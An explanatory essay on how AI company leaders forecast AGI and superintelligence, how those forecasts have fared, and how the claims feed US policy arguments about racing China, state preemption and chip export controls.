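# What AI company leaders say about superintelligence and national competition, and how it is used in politics

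## The speakers, their terms and the form of the argument

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. The heads of the companies trying to build it have said for several years that it may be near, and some of them add that the country that leads in it will gain lasting power over the others. They say so in essays, interviews, congressional testimony and submissions to government, often alongside a request. Their requests have included lighter regulation, help with data centres, a ban on selling advanced chips to China and, in 2026, a government power to halt their own companies' work. Because the same people make both the forecasts and the requests, it helps to know what each of them sells, how they define their terms and what American law already contains.

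### The speakers

All but one of the people below work for a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day) or for a company trying to become one. The exception is Jensen Huang, who sells those companies their chips.

| Speaker | Company | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Subscriptions to the chatbot ChatGPT, and access to its models for other businesses |
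| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Access to its Claude models, chiefly to businesses and programmers |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind | Google's Gemini models, which Google builds into its search and cloud computing services |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang | Meta | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram, which pays for Meta's work on AI |
| Elon Musk | xAI | The chatbot Grok |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Microsoft AI | Microsoft's Copilot assistants, alongside its office software and cloud computing |
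| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | The chips on which most of the others train and run their models |

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, and they spend on computing power long before customers pay for it, so they depend on investors who believe their forecasts. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) concedes that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks weird, and explains it by his company's belief in a future of universal prosperity. Anthropic sold shares to the public in mid-November 2026, in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes as the biggest initial offering in history. Google, Meta and Microsoft can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses, so they depend less on any one forecast, but they also have to justify the spending to shareholders.

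Before Wang joined Meta in 2025 as its chief AI officer, he ran Scale AI, a company that labels training data and supplies the military. Scale won a $249 million contract from the Department of Defense in 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Huang's interest differs from everyone else's. Nvidia profits from the race whichever developer is ahead, and it would like to sell to Chinese developers as well. Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, cost it customers. They cost Anthropic very little, since Anthropic buys computing power and competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back. So when Amodei asks for tighter controls and Huang opposes them, each is also defending his own accounts. That doesn't tell anyone which of them is right. (Huang resigned as chief executive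 on 12 November 2026, during a scandal that drew new attention to Nvidia's China business, and the board took him back 11 days later, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount.)

The speakers also differ in how much they talk about China. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), retelling a Guardian article in *“不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), places Amodei among the most hawkish. Altman and Zuckerberg treat the contest more as a matter of business and economics, Huang supports the use of Chinese models, and Hassabis rarely mentions the country in public. Zuckerberg also makes a different argument about safety. Pillay (2025), in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*, reports his view that AI stays under control when it is held by many people rather than by a single company or government. That view suited Meta, which at the time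 gave away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

A company that asks for regulation may still be acting in its own interest, because a large developer can easily afford audits and lawyers that might put a small one out of business. Regulatory capture is the usual term for regulation that comes to serve the regulated companies rather than the public, and critics have raised this concern about nearly every developer that has asked for rules.

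### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable or cognitive work. This definition is a compromise, because each company has its own. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

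Suppose that somebody predicts AGI by the end of 2028, and that by then a program reasons, writes and codes better than almost anyone but cannot nurse a patient, fit a boiler or pick fruit. By the second wording the forecaster was right. By the Charter's wording the forecaster was quite possibly wrong, since a large share of the work that people do for pay needs hands. (Even that depends on whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, and OpenAI doesn't specify.)

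A definition of AGI is needed to score forecasts and also to tell when one of OpenAI's promises takes effect. In the same Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The company says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

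In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes that he dislikes the term "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI", which he defines in unusual detail. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing experiments and ordering materials, and could work alone for hours, days or weeks. It would have no body but could control existing machines. Its owner could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either on separate tasks or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, which makes his claims easier to check than those of speakers who change their definitions.

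His standard is higher than OpenAI's in some respects and lower in another. The hypothetical program of 2028 could meet it without being able to do physical work. It would fall short if it lost track of its task after an afternoon of unsupervised work, or if it were only as good as a competent professional.

Superintelligence is also loosely defined. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that the word may refer to AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or to AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Musk, in the remarks that Pillay quotes, treats these as separate milestones. They would have very different consequences. A machine slightly better than the best chemist would be a great asset to a chemical company, but nobody would expect it to overturn the balance of power by itself.

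The last basic term, recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building more capable successors, in its full form without human involvement. Its definition also varies. Amadori and colleagues apply the term once AI can do "most or all" of the work of advancing AI research. Lau and colleagues, explaining a bill in Congress that would require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement, describe it as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. A company whose AI writes nearly all the code while people still choose the experiments and judge the results might meet one definition but not the other. If a legal duty depends on the term, someone will have to decide which cases count.

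### The argument in three steps

The race argument puts these terms to political use. Few speakers set it out in full, but it has a regular form:

1. *An arrival claim.* AGI or superintelligence will exist soon, usually within a few years.
2. *A claim about national power.* The country that gets there first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals lastingly.
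3. *A policy request.* The government should therefore do, or refrain from doing, some particular thing.

Recursive self-improvement usually links the first step to the second. If AI does the research that produces better AI, a small lead could grow with each round, and a rival who started a few months late might never catch up. In weaker versions of the second step, the claim is only that the leader will be richer and better armed, not that it will dominate.

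The third step, the request, follows from the other two only with a further premise about what slows whom down, which the speakers often leave unstated. Someone who wants fewer safety rules has to show that the rules delay American developers by a meaningful amount. Someone who asks for public money or faster construction of power stations assumes that computing power and electricity are what hold progress back, and that private investors won't supply enough of them. In 2024, for example, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, according to Transformer, and shortly afterwards launched a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres.

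Amodei favors holding the rival back. In the "entente strategy" he proposed in 2024, a coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, builds quickly and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It then offers other countries a share in the benefits of AI in return for their support. This works only if China cannot soon make or smuggle the chips and equipment it is barred from buying. Nvidia, which calls the controls misguided, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued similarly that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have every incentive to build its own.

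The same first two steps can also lead to a negotiated slowdown. Amadori and colleagues separate people who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world from people who expect humanity to lose control of it. The two camps largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether its makers will be able to control it. If they can't, building it first is worth nothing. Andrea Miotti, a co-author of the paper, founded a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, but the distinction doesn't depend on the merits of that campaign. People who don't expect a catastrophe can also ask for a slowdown. If the winner takes everything, each side has a great deal to fear from losing, so an agreement that stops both from winning might suit them, provided that each can check that the other is keeping to it, which is a large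 condition.

Some speakers make several of these requests at once. The Business Times reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei asked for a government power to halt the development of dangerous models and, in the same essay, backed three bills to tighten controls on chip exports. He favours pacing, which means slowing, but not stopping, gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. But according to Guancha, he holds that the United States can slow down only to the extent that this leaves China no room to catch up. On that view, the chip controls allow the United States to slow down.

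It is also possible to talk about a race while rejecting the first step. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. For officials who think as he does, winning means that the world runs on American hardware, software and standards, and then selling chips abroad looks like progress towards the goal. Transformer makes the connection explicit: without AGI as a finish line, much of the reason for choking off China's chip supply disappears. (Transformer's account is itself an argument that the industry has oversold the race, and the publication discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic.)

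"Lead" therefore needs to be defined as carefully as "AGI". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. A speaker who answers "the best model, by three months" is claiming much less than the second step requires, unless a three-month lead builds on itself.

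### The American rules in the background

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Older laws on fraud, discrimination and copyright apply to AI companies as they do to anyone else. Most large developers have also made voluntary safety commitments to the government, but no court would enforce them.

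President Joe Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that was the closest thing to a set of federal rules on AI. It required developers of the largest models to notify the government of their training runs and share their safety test results, and it told federal agencies to develop standards. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, based on powers Congress has already granted, and the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump did so on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Before then, the order was the main example company heads could cite when they complained of heavy federal regulation.

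The states have been much more active. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 but replaced it with a milder law before any court had ruled on the original. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry group, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group opposes state-by-state regulation, and its count doesn't show how many of those laws affect the training of frontier models.

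This is why the industry is interested in preemption, a federal rule that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Congress can write such a rule as a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or as a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. At the panel Keith covered, the association's head, Matt Schruers, said that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, answered that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on, though he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Neither point depends on China. People make the race argument when they add that a patchwork of state laws would let a rival pull ahead.

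Whether a president can preempt state law without Congress is disputed. The Trump administration has tried to do so through an executive order and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the objections of Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who maintains that neither a president nor an agency has that power.

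Chip exports are different because the executive branch already has authority over them. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer traces the policy partly to a belief among officials and their advisers that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, so the race argument was already influencing policy by then. The Commerce Department writes the rules and grants the licences, and it can loosen or tighten them without a vote in Congress. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

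## What the leaders have said about when superintelligence will arrive

On 23 September 2024, Sam Altman posted a short essay, *The Intelligence Age*, on his blog. "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)," wrote Altman (2024). Counting from that day, 2,000 days end on 16 March 2030 and 3,000 days on 10 December 2032, a window of nearly three years. If "a few" can mean as many as five, the window extends to June 2038, or about eight years. Altman hedged the estimate with "it is possible" and again later in the sentence, which OODA Loop quotes as saying that superintelligence may take longer but that he is confident of getting there. Fortune's headline for its coverage of the essay, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024), kept the uncertainty with "could" but added the word "just".

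Altman's tone was firmer nine months later, in June 2025, when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He gave no date for superintelligence, only for some smaller steps: agents doing real cognitive work in 2025, systems with novel insights in 2026, and robots doing tasks in the real world in 2027.

Other leaders also avoid dates. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in his open letter *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was now in sight and that the rest of the decade would probably be decisive, but he did not say when it would arrive. Mustafa Suleyman's essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the AI he wants Microsoft to build, which would be very capable but always in people's service, and gives no date. Some executives expect a longer wait. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on these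 predictions, records that the head of the Chinese search company Baidu put AGI more than ten years away.

| When said | Speaker and occasion | Term | Date given | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI, post on governing superintelligence | Superintelligence | Within ten years | "Might" |
| March 2024 | Musk, post on X | AI smarter than any single human; than all humans combined | 2025; 2029 | "Probably" |
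| September 2024 | Altman, *The Intelligence Age* | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | "It is possible"; may take longer |
| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 | "Could"; may take much longer |
| January 2025 | Altman, *Reflections* | AGI | None | "Confident we know how to build" it |
| January 2025 | Amodei, essay on DeepSeek and export controls | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026–2027 | "Most likely" |
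| March 2025 | Hassabis, press briefing | AGI | 2030–2035 | Will "start to emerge" |
| June 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Digital superintelligence | None | "Close to building" |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg, *Personal Superintelligence* | Superintelligence | None | In sight |
| September 2025 | Altman, interview with Die Welt | Models that do things people cannot | By 2030 | "Very surprised" if not |
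| October 2025 | OpenAI, livestream | Research intern; automated AI researcher | September 2026; March 2028 | Stated as goals |
| November 2025 | Suleyman, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* | Humanist superintelligence | None | No forecast made |
| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI | "Much less than 5 years" | "I suspect" |
| January 2026 | Musk, World Economic Forum in Davos | AI smarter than any human; than all humanity | End of 2026, or 2027; about 2030 or 2031 | "Might" for the first |
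| February 2026 | Altman, AI summit in Delhi | More intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | End of 2028 | "Could" |
| August 2026 | Altman, interview with TIME | AGI | End of 2026 | An internal system; "expects" |
| August 2026 | Huang, Nvidia earnings call | AGI | Already here | "For many tasks" |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, press briefing | AGI | About now | "Might be about this model" |
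| December 2026 | Altman, Amazon's re:Invent conference | The smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe | OpenAI's next class of models | None |

### How the dates have moved

Altman's forecast dates have moved earlier over time, although he has changed what he is forecasting. They would have moved later if he were simply keeping AGI the same number of years away, as people often joke. The ten years that OpenAI allowed in 2023 run to 2033, and the few thousand days run to around 2030 to 2032. In the Die Welt interview, which Fortune (2025) reported, he said he would be very surprised if there were no "extraordinarily capable models" by 2030. By February 2026 he was suggesting that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close*.

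Musk has pushed back his predicted dates. In July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any single human in 2025, but in January 2026 he moved that date to the end of 2026 or to 2027. Over the same period, he pushed back his date for a later milestone, AI smarter than all people combined, by a year or two.

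Amodei has become more and less confident over time about when powerful AI will arrive, though his dates have barely changed. In October 2024 he used the word "could" and explicitly warned that it might take much longer. Three months later, in an essay arguing for export controls, he called 2026–2027 the most likely period. Anthropic went further in its March 2025 submission to the White House, saying it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei loosened the claim again to "much less than 5 years", which presumably means 2028 or 2029, though nothing he wrote rules out 2030. As Lockwood notes, he added that the capability could take one to five years to spread into office jobs, so it may not show up in employment figures at first.

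Suleyman has also given dates outside his essay. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months, AI would fully automate most tasks that lawyers, accountants and other office workers do at a computer. That means by August 2027 at the latest. It is one of the boldest claims any of these executives has made, although he didn't use the word "superintelligence" for it.

### AGI as an announcement

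In late August 2026 some of the leaders moved from forecasting AGI to declaring it. Altman told TIME, in an interview published on 26 August, that OpenAI was "not quite yet" there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, estimated in the same article that OpenAI was 80% of the way. Altman was optimistic, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, because he expected the company's next model, Astra, to be the first that "actually invents new things in a way that matters".

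OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. At the briefing Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), though he left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified. Within eight days, three senior people at OpenAI had answered the same question with "80%", "not quite yet" and "yes". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials did not formally claim AGI.

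Brockman told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted (Fortune, 2026). Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing". Altman had been more dismissive. He said in 2025 that AGI wasn't a very useful term, and days before the launch he reportedly called it a very poorly defined term and at best "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Yet he had just told TIME that his company would have AGI by around Christmas.

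Does Astra meet the standard in OpenAI's own Charter, which is to outperform humans at most economically valuable work? Business Standard gives some relevant numbers. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. Without human scores on the same tasks these don't settle the matter, but they are not the results one would expect from a system that already does most jobs better than people do. They also leave out all work done by hand. (Fortune remembers the Charter's definition as covering *all* economically valuable work. By that wording Brockman's claim would fail at once.)

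Jensen Huang had already said, on Nvidia's earnings call in the same week as the TIME interview, that AGI had been achieved for many tasks. He added that the industry couldn't agree on what intelligence is or how to measure AGI. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 described the call in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* ("Altman's last battle! AGI delivered in four months", 2026). Limiting the claim to "many tasks" is odd, since AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Huang's evidence was a perfect score by an Nvidia agent called AVO on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games on a 64-by-64 grid whose players aren't told the rules or the goal.

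Nvidia built AVO by adding a lasting memory and a supervisor program to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, without changing the model itself. The supervisor prompts the agent when it keeps repeating itself without making progress. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, objected within hours that Nvidia had run the agent on the public demonstration games, and that a perfect score on those isn't a perfect score on the benchmark.

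A week later, the argument about Astra centred on the same benchmark. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tests models on unpublished games using two harnesses, which are software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

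Many reports then compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison and admits that TNW's launch coverage made the same mistake. Going from 7.8% to 62.7% is still a very large increase for one generation of models.

ARC Prize congratulated OpenAI but declined to call Astra AGI. Its definition is stricter than OpenAI's in one way, because it requires a system to be able to acquire any skill a human can *as efficiently* as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it said a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games are closed and their rules never change, unlike most work. It also believes a real AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and Astra fell short there. This seems logically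 right to me, as far as such a test can go, since failing it counts against a claim of AGI even though passing it wouldn't establish one.

### OpenAI's target for March 2028

The companies' most useful claim about timing concerns automated AI research rather than AGI or superintelligence. On a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI set two dated goals: an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a much more capable automated researcher by March 2028. The Information attributes the prediction to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, while eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* credits Altman. The goals matter because AI that does AI research is how a small lead might grow into a large one.

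On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the first goal met. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the post, by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was spending more than $600 a day on them at the prices customers pay. eWeek notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

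The success figures are more relevant, and they are weaker. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks of four to eight hours, and even those tasks are much shorter than "a few days". An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents produced. OpenAI openly says that its measurements are preliminary and that overall progress probably won't keep pace with them. But the company set the goal, defined it, measured the result and announced it, and its definition is loose enough to include a system that needs a lot of help.

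The second goal has the same problem on a larger scale. Tech Newsday described the target for March 2028 as a "fully autonomous" AI researcher, while OpenAI's September post describes one that can work under human supervision. These could be very different systems. One that ran experiments for a month while a scientist checked on it weekly would meet the second description but not the first. If OpenAI announces success in 2028, it will be worth checking which one it has built. The company also says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it would slow or stop if it couldn't make its systems safe enough, so a missed date might reflect a decision to delay rather than a failure of the technology.

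### Scoring the claims

Scoring a forecast requires knowing what was predicted, by when, and how to check it. Few of the claims above include all three. In an extreme case, speaking to Axios (2026) on 2 September, Altman asked people to trust OpenAI that "much, much, much more capable models" were on the way. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports his claim in December that the next models will be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. This sounds like a forecast of superintelligence, but he named no task on which to check it. (A day earlier OpenAI had published an essay proposing limits on how smart superintelligence should become, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes.) In the same conversation he said that people's expectations of AI will have totally changed by the end of 2027, which is hard to imagine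 turning out false.

If Amodei says that powerful AI *could* come as early as 2026 and it doesn't, he won't have been wrong. Someone who thought there was a one in ten chance could have written the same sentence, and so could someone who was nearly certain, which is how readers tend to understand it. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Altman's timetable in his newsletter post *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, calling it a bold prediction apart from the "may" and the question of what the words mean. Giving a probability would remove this ambiguity, but almost none of the executives attaches one to a dated claim.

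Some of the deadlines have passed, though, and for those a rough verdict is possible.

*Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any single human in 2025 was wrong on any ordinary reading.* GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released after the deadline, scored only 7.8% in the standard harness on games that ordinary people can solve, although by the end of 2025 chatbots could already supply far more facts than any person and beat most people on many exams. Musk's 2020 forecast that AI would be *vastly* smarter than humans by mid-2025 was even further off.

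*Altman was early about agents.* In *Reflections*, the January 2025 post in which he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. The post gave no timeline for AGI itself (VentureBeat, 2025). Agents did appear in 2025, and they could write useful code. But OpenAI's own figures show that even its median researcher made only modest use of them at the start of 2026. Altman recalled at re:Invent that in early 2026 models were not yet a mainstream way to build entire applications. If agents had not yet changed much at OpenAI, they can hardly have changed what companies in general produce. The shift he had said might come in 2025 came in 2026, about a year late.

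*His forecast of novel insights in 2026 was right.* Astra helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that a few days after Astra's release, OpenAI said a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Even someone who wants every line of that proof checked would find it hard to argue that these systems produced nothing new in 2026. He had named the year and called the outcome "likely", and many people in mid-2025 would have bet against it.

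*OpenAI met its goal of a research intern by its own measure*, with the reservations above.

It is too early to judge several other claims. Amodei's "most likely" period for powerful AI runs to the end of 2027. By his definition, powerful AI must be able, among other things, to work alone for hours, days or weeks. The rate of human intervention at OpenAI suggests that its agents couldn't do this reliably by the summer of 2026, though Anthropic's might differ. The deadline for Altman's claim about AGI is only weeks away, but the claim was about an internal system, which outsiders may never see, and he decides whether to call it AGI.

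### What forecasters outside the companies expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI experts and collects forecasts from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. A date from any such survey means little without the definition and condition that came with the question.

Suppose a survey asks when AI will be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in *every* occupation that is mainly non-physical. An AI that outdid nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but was a mediocre negotiator would not count, so the answers should be later than they would be for a looser definition. The survey may also ask forecasters to assume that AGI will arrive at all. If a forecaster sees an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with half of that probability falling before 2050, her median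 date is 2050 if AGI arrives by 2100, but her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. Quoting the 2050 date without the condition would make her sound more certain than she is.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post predictions, show even more clearly how much the definition matters. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first "general AI system" in October 2032. The first question is about a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, answer puzzles about ambiguous sentences, do well on school mathematics and learn an old Atari game. The second also requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and to assemble a model car from its instructions. Much the same forecasters therefore give dates four years apart, largely because the second question includes a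 physical task. Altman's forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 is about twenty months earlier than the Metaculus date for the weaker system.

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, is the outside group whose forecasts are closest to the executives'. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding in early 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. *AI 2027* presented this as one plausible course of events, and Kokotajlo's own median estimate was a little later. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had. In April 2026 it estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with about seven months in earlier years, which again implies earlier dates. The group publishes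 its model and explains when and why it changes its mind, which is more than any of the companies does for its chief executive's predictions.

None of these forecasters has a record good enough to justify simply trusting them over the executives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts in the field put it at 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

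Prominent sceptics have been no better at predicting specific abilities. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2022 that no model trained purely on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, ChatGPT's successors were answering such questions correctly.

Sceptics have mostly been wrong about particular tests, which AI passed sooner than they thought possible, while executives have mostly been wrong about broad effects. Agents changing what companies produce and machines surpassing every person, for example, have come later than executives said or not at all. Both errors are possible if AI scores well on tests long before it works reliably, and OpenAI's data on how often its researchers have to step in suggest that this is roughly what has happened. The gap between test scores and reliable work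 may not last, however. Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that AI would keep needing many more moves than people to solve an unfamiliar game, even when it succeeded, but with the provider adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels.

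## How a forecast becomes a claim about national power

Someone who accepts a forecast that AGI will exist by 2028 could conclude that the United States should hurry, that it should sign a treaty with China, or that it hardly matters which country builds AGI first because everyone else will follow within a year. Concluding that "our country must be first" requires several more claims, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

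| Premise | What has to hold for it to be true |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI is near | It arrives before the rival can catch up by ordinary means, such as building its own chip industry |
| It gives decisive military and economic power | Better research quickly becomes weapons and goods in large numbers, and the weapons defeat existing defences, including nuclear deterrents |
| A small lead can become permanent | AI speeds up AI research, the results don't leak, and the follower can't stop the leader in time |
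| An authoritarian rival will take the lead otherwise | The rival is able to and wants to, and no agreement would hold it back |
| So one's own country must be first | The winner can control what it builds, and the attempt to win doesn't start a war |

The last row is the conclusion, but it has conditions of its own, and neither of them concerns how good the rival's AI is.

The claims about power and permanence together amount to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, which is much more than a lead. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the only atomic bombs, about as large a lead in weapons as any country has ever had, but the Soviet Union still built its own, with help from spies. Anyone who thinks AI will be different has to explain what would stop rivals from catching up.

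### The argument in full

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), is still the fullest statement of the race argument. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, working day and night on military technology and making a century of progress in less than a decade. He argues that a country with a lead of one to three years could then defeat its rivals as thoroughly as the American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. A technological edge of 20 to 30 years decided the ground fighting in that war in 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while the Iraqis lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if AI improves itself fast enough.

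He also argues that China could win. It can make chips that are good enough, if more expensive, and it builds power stations much faster than the United States does. He thinks it could also steal the best American methods, because the labs' security is so poor that breaking in would be trivial. A dictator with superintelligence would command robot police that never disobey, so no coup or uprising could remove him. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes an interview in which he described the stakes as "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives".

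In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei was answering people who thought that a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had made chip controls pointless. He argues that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will take millions of chips, and that American companies will have them. If China gets them too, he says, the world will be "bipolar". If it doesn't, the world will be "unipolar", at least temporarily, with only the United States and its allies owning such systems. He says it is unclear whether that would last, and claims only "at least the possibility" that a temporary lead could become durable, since AI can help make smarter AI.

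In a bipolar world, he thinks, China might take a commanding lead even with AI of equal quality, because it could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses and has a large industrial base. That gives Americans a reason to fear parity. But if factories and political focus can turn equal AI into dominance, they can presumably also make up for slightly worse AI, so a small American lead wouldn't be decisive. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, concedes that China could overcome having weaker models by putting them to use faster and selling them more cheaply.

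Aschenbrenner and Amodei also disagree about chips. Aschenbrenner expected electricity and industrial mobilisation to limit the largest training runs, and he gave China a reasonable chance of making enough chips within a few years. Amodei says only well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting millions of them. The evidence so far supports Amodei. According to an analysis of company plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. However, those figures compare the companies' output rather than each country's use, and Chinese developers also smuggle American chips and rent them in data centres abroad. The same paper includes a broader estimate that America would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened the controls.

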